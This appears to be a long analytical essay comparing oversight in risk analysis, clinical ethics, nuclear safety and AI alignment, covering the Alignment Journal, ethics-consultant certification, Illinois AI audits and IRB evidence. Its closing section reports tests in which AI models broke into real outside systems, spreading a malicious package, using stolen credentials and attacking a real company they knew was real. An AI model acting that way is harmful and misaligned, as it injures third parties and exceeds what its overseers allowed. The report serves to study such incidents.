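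Gail Charnley, a former president, answered that taking positions had bitterly divided other societies. Paul Slovic raised a deeper objection based on his research, which had found that scientists' views on risk often depend on their sex, whether they work in industry or a university, and whether they prefer an equal society to a hierarchical one. If he was right, the result of a vote on a disputed chemical would partly depend on who had joined the society. That is a strong argument against voting on particular hazards, but a weaker one against defending good methods, on which members agreed more.

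The society moved slowly towards this distinction. A committee under Ann Fisher set out the options in 1993 and planned a vote for the following year, but Deisler and Schwing found no sign that it took place. From 1995 the society arranged briefings for congressional staff, at which members spoke only for themselves. In 2000 its council accepted a short set of shared principles. In 2007 its president, Kimberly Thompson, wanted to discuss, while no dispute was forcing a decision, whether the society could speak up for risk analysis itself. Two years later the federal government asked for ideas on revising its system for reviewing regulations. The society came close to taking an official position when eighteen past presidents answered as an ad hoc committee, as the committee's chairman recalled in Wiener's *SRA Inducts Past Pioneers into the Pantheon of Risk Analysis*.

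Under the Society for Risk Analysis' current rule, *SRA Policy on Promoting Risk Science in Decision Making* (June 2022), the society should promote sound methods but not recommend policies. In rare cases its council may endorse a policy if experts, affected groups and citizens have already reached a consensus and a proper risk analysis supports it, but few live controversies could meet these conditions.

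The Health Physics Society, whose members work on radiation safety, routinely takes official positions. Under its published procedure, a committee of five past, present and future presidents oversees the drafting of each position, and the board approves it. Some positions are mild. *Uncertainty in Risk Assessment* (2024), for example, supports unbiased assessments that use the best available data and consider uncertainty. The Society for Risk Analysis could take the same position under its own rule, because this is advice about method.

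Neutrality probably did risk analysts little harm in their biggest dispute of the 2000s, over the White House's plan for one standard for every agency. The society took no side, but it held a two-day public forum in May 2006 and a lunch session that drew more than 100 people. It had past presidents on both sides, so an official position might well have split it. Members still influenced the outcome, mainly through the National Research Council committee that Ahearne chaired. Neutrality would do more harm in a field without a respected outside body to judge its disputes.

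Employees of AI companies have made a public appeal without a professional society. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. An open letter avoids Charnley's problem because people who disagree don't sign. But officials can't learn from it how many colleagues refused, or how much the signers know about the risks. McAleese's 2025 list had about 90 technical safety staff at frontier developers. Even if the true number had tripled by the following summer, most of the signers must have had other jobs. The letter is good evidence that concern extends well beyond the safety teams, but it can't replace a considered judgment by alignment researchers.

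### The Alignment Journal

The founders of the Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018 for technical alignment research, said that twenty years earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal. They said they chose an online forum because it offered much faster and more comprehensive peer review (quoted in Pablo 2022, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki).

Eight years later, in 2026, another group decided that this had not been enough and announced the Alignment Journal. Its two managing editors are the physicist Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, who used to work at Australia's national science agency. Eight senior editors decide what it publishes. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the mathematical alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, and Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Google DeepMind. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities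 Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the first year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund contributed more money. NTT Research, where Riedel is a senior scientist, provides non-financial support. The journal belongs for now to a charity called Principles of Intelligence but is expected to become independent.

Its most unusual feature is that it pays reviewers. Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues, in *An Alignment Journal*, suggest $500 to $2,000 a review and give a sample formula:

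- $100, plus $20 for each page of the paper
- double that sum for an excellent review
- $100 for each week before a four-week deadline
- $300 for writing the "reviewer abstract"

For a 20-page paper, a reviewer would earn $600 for an ordinary review delivered a week early, and $1,500 for an excellent one delivered two weeks early with the abstract. The founders think about $3,000 a paper is reasonable, because they estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. Review would add 1.5 to 6 percent to that cost.

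A reviewer abstract is a summary of one to three paragraphs that a reviewer writes to help people decide whether to read a paper. It covers the paper's weaknesses as well as its findings. Authors don't have to agree with it, and they can withdraw the paper if they find the wording intolerable and the editors can't broker a compromise. Reviewers stay anonymous while they work, and the journal normally publishes their names if it accepts the paper. The organisers tried payments and reviewer abstracts at a conference in 2025, at about $850 a paper. Authors and reviewers argued over the abstracts less than expected. First reports came in promptly but later replies were slow, possibly because payment depended on the first report.

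The journal first invited selected authors to submit, and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. Its founders hope eventually to publish papers about a month after receiving them, but expect to be slower at first. Even if the journal opened on time, it could have published very little by December, so we can learn more about it from its plans than from its record.

### What would peer review add?

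Riedel and colleagues justify the journal by criticising the alternatives:

| Where researchers publish now | Main attraction | Main weakness, according to Riedel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional journals | Academic standing | Slow and expensive, and editors often don't know the alignment literature |
| Machine-learning conferences | Prestige, and faster decisions than journals | Rushed reviewers from a restricted pool, and too much weight on short-term performance |
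| Workshops | Some welcome good alignment research | Weak quality control, and papers that do little for a career |
| Preprints and online forums | Almost immediate publication | Only the most popular work gets close expert attention |

These criticisms come from people starting a competitor, but the last one is persuasive. A forum post that interests many people gets careful comments, but a difficult proof by an unknown researcher may get none, whereas an editor can pay somebody to read it.

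Peer review delays only the journal's endorsement of a paper, because every paper must already be available as a preprint that other researchers can read and use. The delay could still be a serious drawback for a claim about a particular model, which its developer may have replaced by the time the reviewers finish. But the editors want papers whose main claim would still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared, so much of what they publish should go out of date slowly.

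Finding mistakes in papers has also become cheap. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave each of its 22,977 submissions an AI-written review within a day, for less than $1 a paper. Respondents to a follow-up survey rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, and one of the largest gaps was in spotting technical errors. The AI reviewers were worse at judging whether a paper was new or important, and only about 14 percent of human reviewers said the AI review had changed their assessment. Models have improved since then. The case for spending $3,000 on human reviewers therefore depends mainly on their judgment of what matters, and on whether outsiders trust a named expert more than a machine.

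The founders also hope that a journal will help funders and researchers in neighbouring fields recognise good work. Risk analysts' experience suggests that this hope should be modest. *Risk Analysis* had been publishing for 17 years when the society's 200 letters raised no money for university centres.

The journal's narrow scope is a more serious drawback. It favours theory, formal frameworks and precise conceptual arguments, though it also welcomes rigorous experiments on misalignment in the most capable models. It normally rejects benchmarks, as well as tests of dangerous capabilities that offer no theoretical advance. For now it is also unlikely to review papers on governance, ethics or practical security. The organisers sensibly limit the scope because they can only judge subjects in which they have a good editor, and because they fear that a new technical journal would lose credibility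 if it published work that seemed to lack rigour. But regulators and developers rely heavily on capability tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, and most of those tests will have to be reviewed elsewhere.

A field that starts narrow can broaden later. The founders of *Risk Analysis* meant to concentrate on human health and safety and could not decide whether to include the psychology of risk, but the journal later covered risks of every kind. *Hastings Center Studies* is a less encouraging precedent. It asked broad questions, but after money and attention went elsewhere, bioethicists did not return to those questions in the way Callahan wanted.

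The Alignment Journal's scope also does little to address the lack of independent replication that Navaie found in alignment papers. Reviewers can check a proof by reading it, but they usually can't tell from a paper whether an experiment would replicate. The editors encourage authors to share code and data, and they want refutations of published results. But when they launched the project, they had no plans to accept replications of experiments.

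## What do professional credentials guarantee?

A hospital that wants help with a disputed case has to judge the adviser before it gets the advice, whereas peer reviewers judge a finished paper. For decades American hospitals had little to go on, because anyone could call themselves a clinical ethicist. Bioethicists argued for twenty years about certifying consultants and ended up with a voluntary exam. Risk analysts never created a general licence, and in nuclear power other experts check the study instead of the analyst. Illinois has taken a third approach to AI by requiring outside auditors to check the company.

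### Twenty years to an exam

In 1997 a task force of 21 people from two bioethics societies drafted national standards for ethics consultation. They expected to argue most about whether to make the standards compulsory, but voted unanimously to keep them voluntary. *Standards will keep 'lone ranger' consultants from saving the day* (1997) gives some of their reasons. A teaching hospital and a nursing home need different things from a consultant, and in many regions people had nowhere to study bioethics. The task force also let committee members pool their knowledge, so no single member needed all of it. Its final report, the *Core Competencies* of 1998, discouraged certifying individuals.

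Opinion shifted as bioethicists learned more about what happened in hospitals. In *Strategies to Improve Health Care Ethics Consultation*, the physician Ellen Fox (2016) summarised a 2007 national study that found that practices varied widely, many consultants had little training, and hospitals rarely evaluated their work. According to *Updated core competencies for consults are important milestone for bioethics*, the second edition of the competencies described holding individual consultants to a standard as valuable, but did not endorse any way of doing so. Joseph Fins, a former president of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), went further in *ASBH to address lack of national standard for ethics consultation*, calling the lack of any assessment "a patient safety issue".

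The Hastings Center's *Improving the Quality of Clinical Ethics Consultants* (2013) describes a two-step assessment proposed by a task force that Fins had set up. Candidates would first submit a portfolio with their training, their philosophy of clinical ethics, letters of evaluation and discussions of cases. Those who passed would take an oral exam based partly on the portfolio. Fins, Kodish and colleagues tried the first step on 23 portfolios in *A Pilot Evaluation of Portfolios for Quality Attestation of Clinical Ethics Consultants* (2016). They found the process feasible, and the scores were reasonably well spread. The spread suggests that the assessors could tell candidates apart, but not that the higher scorers gave better advice.

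ASBH then chose a format that was cheaper to run. In 2017 it formed a certification commission, which used interviews and surveys to work out what consultants do and hired a testing company to help turn the findings into an exam. The commission began accepting applications in June 2018. People who pass may put HEC-C, for Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified, after their names.

### What the exam tests

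Candidates need a bachelor's degree in any subject and 400 hours of clinical ethics experience in the previous four years. They have three hours to answer 110 multiple-choice questions, 100 of which count. ASBH's *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified (HEC-C) Examination Candidate Handbook* (2020) divides the questions into four areas:

| Area | Share of questions | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
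| Assessment | 32% | Identify the central ethical question in a case |
| Analysis | 28% | Weigh the arguments for and against each option |
| Process | 27% | Decide who should take part in the consultation |
| Evaluation and quality improvement | 13% | Notice when one ward keeps sending the same problem |

The exam cost $450 for ASBH members and $650 for others in 2021, and the certificate lasts five years.

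A group of experts sets the pass mark by a standard method in professional testing, estimating how likely a minimally competent candidate would be to answer each of the 100 questions correctly. If the estimates averaged 0.7, the pass mark would be 70, before an adjustment for measurement error. But the pass mark depends on what the experts imagine a minimally competent consultant would know, because nobody had a group of proven good consultants to compare candidates with.

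The commission set the experience requirement in a similar way. *The Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified Program* (Antommaria, Feudtner and colleagues, 2020), written by members of the commission, reports that about three quarters of the consultants they surveyed spent a quarter of their time or less on consultation, and 58 percent handled ten or fewer formal consultations a year. A higher threshold would have excluded people at small hospitals. The commission also declined to define a consultation or require a minimum number of them, so two people with 400 hours may have done very different work.

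### Few consultants have taken it

*Task Force Aims to Grow HEC-C Program* (2023) reports that 779 people had earned the certificate by June 2023, while more than 27,000 were doing ethics consultations in the United States. The program's public directory listed 1,010 people in August 2026, still less than 4 percent of the 27,000 figure. Growth seems to have slowed from roughly 170 people a year to about 75, although the directory may omit some holders and others will have let their certificates lapse.

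The low share is understandable, since most of the 27,000 are doctors, nurses, social workers and chaplains who consult occasionally. Half of the hospitals with a consultation service handled three cases or fewer in a year, and someone who helps with one or two cases has little reason to take the exam. Certified consultants probably handle a disproportionately large share of the cases, because the big teaching hospitals that employ full-time ethicists also have the most cases.

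Employers have given consultants only modest reasons to apply for the certificate. ASBH's task force surveyed 134 certificate holders in late 2022. Employers had paid some or all of the fees for about half of them, but only 10 percent had received a raise or a promotion. Wasserman, Brummett and Navin (2023), in *It's Worth What You Can Sell It for*, surveyed 133 ethicists in 2020 and found that the certificate did not predict pay after controlling for experience and having a medical degree. Their pay analysis covered only about 60 people, and the certificate was then two years old, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

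The bioethicist Craig Klugman had predicted this difficulty in *Certifying Clinical Ethics* when the program began. Hospitals spend considerable money checking doctors' credentials because they can bill for doctors' work, but they have no billing code for ethics consultation. Klugman also looked through job advertisements in public health, a larger and richer field that had offered a certifying exam since 2008, and found none that required it.

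The American Institute of Health Care Professionals, a private provider of continuing education, now sells a certificate with almost the same name as the HEC-C, the "Certified Health Care Ethics Consultant" (HCEC-C). Fox compared the two in *One Letter Apart*, using public information from August 2026. An independent body has accredited the HEC-C program, which requires practical experience and a separate exam. Candidates for the HCEC-C qualify by completing the institute's own courses and initially need no practice hours. The only exams Fox could identify in those courses are open-book. Fox holds the HEC-C herself, but these differences are easy to check.

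Only one person appeared in the HCEC-C's public directory, so few hospitals can have been misled so far. If more were, the problem would be hard to fix, because no dedicated licensing board decides who may use either title. ASBH owns trademarks on its names, but a trademark suit is slow and might fail. Fox advises hospitals to specify which certificates they accept, as many already do for CPR training. Clinical ethics is still not a profession, because it has no control over who may practise.

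### Are certified consultants any better?

Supporters of certification begin by comparing ethics consultants with other hospital staff. Chris Feudtner, who chaired the commission, pointed out that the other people who provide services to hospital patients have credentials. He thought a certificate would persuade hospitals to pay for ethics consultation properly, and that hospitals could hardly improve a service that people provided as a side job. Some health systems had begun to advertise their first posts for ethics consultants. This argument is about status and money as much as skill, though better funding could improve the advice.

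Klugman worried that a fixed list of skills might exclude people who had a lot to offer bioethics, which had drawn in philosophers, lawyers, nurses and theologians. Hospitals also use several methods of consultation, including mediation, in which the consultant tries not to steer the outcome, and he worried that an exam might push them all towards one. He feared that clinical ethics would become a medical subspecialty. The entry requirement of a bachelor's degree is low enough to exclude few of the people he had in mind, but that also makes the certificate less informative.

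Trevor Bibler, a supporter, raised the most practical objection. In Baylor College of Medicine's *What makes a 'good' clinical ethicist?*, he noted that the average consultant spends about 100 hours a year on clinical ethics, or 400 over four years. He thought the hours requirement should depend on how long it takes to become good at the work, not on how much of it people usually do. He could imagine a certified consultant who lacked empathy or communicated badly, and he knew experts who refused to take the exam. An administrator might still treat the certificate as the line between good and inadequate ethicists. Bibler planned to take the exam anyway, hoping that the program would later assess how people practise.

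The commission accepts much of this. Antommaria and colleagues write that certification "does not assure expertise" in any profession, and that hospitals still need interviews, references and supervision. They defend multiple-choice questions because examiners can grade them consistently, whereas examiners differ in how they rate simulated consultations. They would welcome a reliable test of communication and reasoning, but did not know of one. On its web page *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified Program*, ASBH claims only that the certificate affirms "basic competence".

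No published study appears to show that certified ethics consultants do better work than uncertified ones. The commission conceded in 2020 that there was little evidence linking a consultant's degrees or experience to the quality of their work. The main trials of whether ethics consultation helps patients took place before the certificate existed, so they could not compare the two groups. Such a comparison would also need an agreed measure of a good consultation, which bioethicists don't have. The certificate is reasonable evidence that someone knows the standard literature and has spent some time on cases, which hospitals could not assume before 2018.

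### Nuclear engineers review the study

Risk analysts come from too many fields for one exam to cover. But nuclear plant owners use probabilistic risk assessments to support requests to regulators, such as for permission to test a pump less often, so the industry needed some assurance of the assessments' quality. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a standard for these assessments in 2002, and published later editions jointly with the American Nuclear Society (ANS). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission endorses the ASME/ANS standard, with some qualifications, in its Regulatory Guide 1.200.

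The standard divides an assessment into parts, such as the events that can start an accident, human error and equipment data, and sets detailed requirements for each. It specifies what analysts must cover but mostly lets them choose how. Many requirements have more than one level. At a lower level, analysts may use industry-wide failure rates, while a higher level requires the plant's own records for the equipment that matters most. An owner can match the quality of the study to the decision that depends on it.

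A team of outside experts next reviews the study against the requirements and records each shortcoming. A study that ignored common-cause failures would fall short, whatever its analysts' qualifications. The standard also requires documentation that reviewers can follow, which Lewis's group had found missing from the *Reactor Safety Study*. The owner must correct the shortcomings or explain why they don't affect the decision. The regulator's staff can then concentrate on the assumptions that matter most to the request, without rechecking the whole study.

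This system still depends on its reviewers. The standard bars them from judging their own work and requires relevant experience, but many come from other plants or from consultancies that serve the industry, so they may miss the same problems the industry does. A study can also meet every requirement and still be wrong, because nobody can confirm an accident rate of one in 100,000 years by observing a single plant. But a reviewer can find a particular mistake in a study and have it corrected, which an exam taken years earlier cannot do.

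### Illinois will audit companies

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its procedures work.

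Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the audit terms. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but may require auditors to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

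The auditor must judge whether the company has substantially complied with the Act and whether its internal controls work, including whether the managers responsible have real authority. These are narrower questions than whether its models are safe. As with California's law, a company may be able to pass by following a weak framework, and the public might misread a favorable report as Bibler feared administrators would misread the HEC-C.

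Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for company accounts, but no accepted standards exist for auditing the safety of frontier AI. Auditors must also have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but the Act does not create a licence to certify that competence.

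Latham & Watkins expects few candidates at first. Financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. Firms that audit cybersecurity might be able to learn AI safety by 2028. Because the Act counts contracted experts, the most likely arrangement is probably a large audit firm that brings in a few alignment researchers. Large accounting firms did most of the first audits of online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, which suggests that big companies prefer auditors they already know.

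### Who should approve the auditors?

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 differ on whether to approve people, firms or the audit itself. In its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (September 2025), the British government considered certifying individual professionals, certifying their methods and accrediting their firms. It favoured starting with individuals because standards for methods and firms were immature, and it planned a code of ethics and a list of the skills auditors need. The history of the HEC-C, a certification for healthcare ethics consultants, suggests that unless the government or large customers insist on certified auditors, certification could take a long time and give clients little information.

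ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for the firms that certify companies' AI management systems, including the competence of their audit teams. These firms can confirm that a developer has procedures for managing risk and follows them, which is close to what Illinois wants, but the standard does not tell them how to test a frontier model for dangerous behaviour. California's SB 813, a bill that stalled in 2025, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. This protection would have given developers a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

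*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, is closer to the nuclear approach. It proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. The lowest involves a limited review over a fixed period, and the highest would require continuous checks that could detect a developer trying to deceive the auditor. A reader could then tell a brief review from a thorough one, even if the same firm did both. But the levels can't yet replace detailed requirements like those for reactors. The nuclear standard appeared 27 years after the *Reactor Safety Study*, and reactors change much more slowly than AI models.

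Alignment employers already treat fellowships as an informal credential. Programs such as MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program pay newcomers to do research under an experienced mentor for several months. MATS reports that about 80 percent of its alumni work on AI safety, and Anthropic reports that more than 40 percent of its first group of fellows later joined the company full-time. Both programs select from many applicants, so these figures don't measure how much the training adds. But an employer can read a fellow's research and ask the mentor about it, so a fellowship is more like Fins's portfolio than a multiple-choice exam.

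A fellowship is a weaker signal of auditing ability. It shows that someone can do alignment research, but an auditor under SB 315 must also sample records, interview managers and test whether a company's controls work in practice.

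## Did ethics review and risk assessment reduce harm?

Hospitals and regulators pay for certificates, audits and reviews in the hope that fewer people will get hurt. Researchers can check whether this works by looking at compliance, decision quality or harm avoided. Compliance means that people followed the required procedure, for example that a review board kept minutes. Decision quality means that they judged well on the evidence they had. Harm avoided is the number of injuries or deaths that the certificates, audits and reviews prevented. Compliance is by far the easiest to observe, but a board that keeps complete minutes can still make a terrible decision.

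| | Compliance | Decision quality | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRBs | Federal inspectors check records and procedures | A few studies of board meetings, and of one project sent to many boards | No accepted measure |
| Ethics consultation | Accreditors ask hospitals for a way to handle disputes | Mostly surveys of whether people found it helpful | A handful of randomised trials, all in intensive care |
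| Nuclear risk assessment | Outside reviewers check each study against a standard | Faults that analysts found and owners fixed | Too few accidents to tell |

### One study, many boards

Studies run at several hospitals are a natural test of review boards, because each board receives the same plan. Organisers of a European study that observed patients with brain injuries applied to 66 boards. According to *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*, approval took from one day to nearly a year, and the boards disagreed about whether the study was purely observational. In Canada, researchers studying care around childbirth applied to 16 boards, each with its own application form. *Ethics review as a component of institutional approval* reports a median wait of 42 days, with a range of 4 to 443.

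American boards were quicker in another project. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) followed a quality improvement study through 14 boards. Twelve used a faster procedure for low-risk research and two held a full meeting. Approval took 14 days on average, but local researchers had already spent 45 days submitting their applications. Patel and colleagues suspect that unclear rules caused much of that earlier delay. A count of the boards' own working days would miss it. Each extra application also adds work, and *IRB challenges in multisite studies* cites an estimate that repeated reviews delayed one national study by six to eight months.

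These comparisons show that boards disagree, but not which boards were right. The European, Canadian and American projects were all low-risk, so review had little harm to prevent and any delay looks wasteful. A board that spent a year reviewing a dangerous drug trial might have used the time well. Since 2020, American rules have required a single board for most federally funded studies at several sites, which removes much of the duplication.

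Charles Lidz and colleagues examined the quality of decisions more directly by studying 104 reviews by 20 panels at ten medical institutions. According to the summary in *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, the panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88 percent of cases, but half of the reviews did not compare risks and benefits. Among reviews of studies with more than minimal risk, 21 percent did not cover ways to reduce that risk.

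Some members may have settled those questions in writing before the meeting. But *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* also reports that most of the changes boards requested concerned consent documents. A badly designed trial exposes people to risk without producing useful knowledge, even if its consent form is clear. Yet in interviews cited in *Flying Blind*, board members admitted that they did not systematically check whether a study was scientifically sound.

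### What federal inspectors check

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked for better evidence and found very little. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversee about 2,300 American boards, some of them jointly. According to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), neither agency had ever assessed how well the boards protect people. Their inspectors checked whether boards followed the regulations, and the faults the FDA cited most often in its formal letters were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. From 2010 to 2021, OHRP completed an average of seven inspections a year and the FDA about 133.

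The health department's inspector general recommended work on performance measures for review boards in 1998, and a presidential commission on bioethics made a similar recommendation in 2011. But GAO found no validated measure in the published research. A volunteer's safety also depends on the investigator, the sponsor and the hospital, so a trial in which nobody gets hurt does not show that the board prevented harm. Officials had considered a national database of medical problems during studies, but many commenters doubted that its figures would be valid. Such figures would make a board that reviews cancer drugs look far more dangerous than one that reviews questionnaires.

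GAO listed substitutes, including surveys of volunteers and mock protocols, which are invented studies that test whether a board notices the ethical problems. GAO had tried something similar in 2009, when it approached three boards with a study of a fictitious device and one approved it. Mock protocols measure boards' decisions directly, without anyone having to be harmed.

More than fifty years after IRBs became a legal requirement, nobody knows how much harm they prevent. GAO later closed its recommendation on effectiveness and counted it as implemented because the health department had convened experts to discuss possible measures, though the department did not adopt any. Outside researchers can't easily measure effectiveness either. When Klitzman et al. asked to study boards at work, the four largest commercial ones all refused (*When IRBs Say No to Participating in Research about Single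 IRBs*).

Ethics review and risk assessment probably prevent some harm. American researchers could hardly repeat the Tuskegee study today, and ethics review is one likely reason. But lawsuits, journalists and changed attitudes among doctors are others, and no one has found a way to separate their effects.

### Is review mainly a veto?

Critics of bioethics argue that ethics review does more harm than good, because it works almost entirely as a veto. A board can stop or delay a study, but it can't order anyone to run a valuable one. Its members may face blame if a volunteer dies, but nobody can identify the patients who died waiting for a treatment. Suppose a new drug will save 1,000 lives a year and review delays its arrival by 42 days, the Canadian median. About 115 people (1,000 × 42/365) whom the drug would have saved die during the delay. Review would have to prevent a great deal of harm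 to volunteers to outweigh those deaths.

The calculation assumes that nothing else was delaying the drug. Researchers can often raise money or prepare hospitals while they wait, and most studies never lead to a treatment. But even if the delay does much less harm than calculated, the imbalance in blame remains and gives boards a reason to be too cautious.

Defenders reply that bioethicists are the wrong people to blame. They say boards are responding to vague federal rules and the fear of lawsuits, and that lawyers, doctors and administrators would keep running the boards without bioethicists. *Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research* likewise attributes boards' inappropriate or unnecessary demands to ambiguous guidelines and local worries about liability. Bioethicists have also campaigned for faster research. In 2020 Peter Singer, Nir Eyal and Arthur Caplan signed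 an open letter supporting trials that would deliberately expose vaccinated volunteers to the coronavirus.

The history supports most of this reply, since health officials required review committees before the first bioethics centre opened. But bioethicists helped write the Belmont principles and gave review much of its moral authority, so they share some responsibility for how review works. The reply also defends only the bioethicists, not the boards. Federal inspections may even make the boards worse, because administrators have good reason to put effort into meeting minutes if inspectors check for missing ones.

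### A randomised trial of ethics consultation

Hospital ethics consultants have faced a stricter test than review boards. In 2003 Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues published a randomised trial in intensive care units at seven American hospitals. Nurses looked for patients over whose treatment a dispute had begun or seemed likely, for example because relatives wanted everything done and doctors thought more treatment was futile. A computer assigned 278 patients to be offered an ethics consultation and 273 to usual care. Nanavaty (2003), in *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial*, gives the results:

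| | Offered consultation | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 278 | 273 |
| Received a consultation | 211 | 77 |
| Died in hospital | 173 (63%) | 156 (57.8%) |
| Average days in hospital, among those who died | 8.66 | 11.62 |
| Average days in intensive care, among those who died | 6.42 | 7.86 |
| Average days on a ventilator, among those who died | 6.52 | 8.22 |
| Average days of artificial food and fluids, among those who died | 7.36 | 8.38 |

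The differences in hospital, intensive care and ventilator days were statistically significant, but those in feeding and deaths were not. Schneiderman's team concluded that consultation reduced treatment that was unlikely to help, without affecting mortality.

The conclusion about mortality is weaker than it sounds. Nanavaty, a critical-care doctor, pointed out that the trial may have been too small to detect a real difference of about five percentage points. The published counts give a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 points fewer deaths with consultation to 13 points more. If consultation led some families to stop treatment, the patients may have wanted that, but counts of days and deaths can't show whether they did.

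The comparison of days has a related problem, because it covers only patients who died. Randomisation made the two full groups similar, but the patients who died in one group may differ from those who died in the other. If consultation led doctors to withdraw treatment early from a few patients who would otherwise have survived, their short stays would lower the average among the dead, which would look like a reduction in futile treatment. On the other hand, 77 patients in the usual-care group had a consultation anyway, which probably made any real effect look smaller.

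Schneiderman later worked on a second trial, which found no benefit. In *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU*, Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues (2013) sent an ethicist to every patient in one group who had spent five days in intensive care, before anyone had noticed a dispute. Of the 384 patients in the trial, those who died had spent 11 days in intensive care in both groups. Perhaps an ethicist helps mainly when there is a dispute to settle.

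Reviews of the evidence disagree partly because they cover different interventions and outcomes. *Ethical case interventions for adult patients*, a Cochrane review, found four randomised trials with 1,165 patients and could not determine whether ethics consultation works. None of the trials directly measured the review's main outcomes, such as distress, patients' involvement in decisions and quality of life. *Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Minimizing Physical Restraints Use in Intensive Care Units* cites moderate to high quality evidence that consultation shortens intensive care stays by 1.21 days. *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 trials of ways to involve patients and families, including both of Schneiderman's. Patients who died had slightly shorter stays, but relatives were no less anxious or depressed.

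### Was the reactor estimate right?

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, meaning one reactor running for one year. American commercial reactors have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years, so the expected number of melts is:

5,000 × 1/20,000 = 0.25

There has been one core melt in 5,000 reactor-years, at Three Mile Island. That is four times the expected number of 0.25, but if the estimate were exactly right, the chance of at least one melt would still be about 22 percent (1 − e^(−0.25)). At the 95 percent confidence level, one melt is compatible with a true rate between about 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 900 per reactor-year.

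The worldwide record is longer, at roughly 20,000 reactor-years. It adds Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted.

| Record | Expected melts | Observed | Chance of at least that many if the estimate is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.25 | 1 | 22% |
| World, counting accidents | 1 | 3 | 8% |
| World, counting melted reactors | 1 | 5 | 0.4% |

The 0.4 percent figure is weaker evidence against the estimate than it seems, because it treats the three Fukushima reactors as independent when a single tsunami disabled them all. Rasmussen's team had also studied two American plants, not the Soviet design used at Chernobyl. The worldwide accident record is therefore a poor test of whether the estimate was right for the reactors the team studied, though it is a good reason not to apply the estimate everywhere.

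How well the estimate fits the American record also depends on when one checks. American reactors had run for only 400 to 500 reactor-years when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, and the estimate implied about a 2 percent chance of a core melt by then. The estimate looks better now, after decades without another melt. But owners improved equipment and training after the accident, so the later record partly reflects safer reactors than the ones the estimate described.

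Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 20,000 would take about 60,000 reactor-years without a melt. The United States has a little over 90 reactors, so collecting that much data there would take more than 600 years. Chemical risk estimates are even harder to check. The ten extra cancers among a million people in the earlier example could not be detected among the roughly 400,000 people who would get cancer anyway.

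### Faults that engineers had missed

Engineers can also judge probabilistic risk assessment by the faults it helps them find. Besides showing the importance of small leaks and human error, Rasmussen's team found a weakness at one of the two plants. Two valves in a row kept the reactor's high-pressure water out of weaker pipes that ran outside the containment building. If both failed, the pipes could burst and radioactive material would bypass the containment. One valve could fail unnoticed, leaving only the other. In 1981 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants with this arrangement to test the valves for leaks.

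The method also drew attention to a complete loss of mains and backup power, which can disable many safety systems at once. In 1988 the commission required every American plant to be able to withstand such a blackout for a set time. The tsunami at Fukushima caused this kind of blackout. The plant's owner had underestimated how high a wave could be, and a fault tree built on that assumption would have badly underestimated the risk.

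Since 1979 the commission has also analysed near misses. Its staff take an actual event, such as the failure of a backup generator, and use the plant's event trees to calculate how likely it was to lead to core damage. If the chance was at least one in a million, they count the event as a precursor. Precursors, unlike meltdowns, are common enough to show trends. But the calculation leaves out any possible accident that is missing from the trees.

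### AI models that left their tests

Alignment researchers had near misses of their own to study in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during tests. Each model had to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

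- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Its written reasoning recognised that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise.
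- An internal research model broke into outside systems and stopped once it recognised that they were real. In most reruns from earlier points, it carried on.
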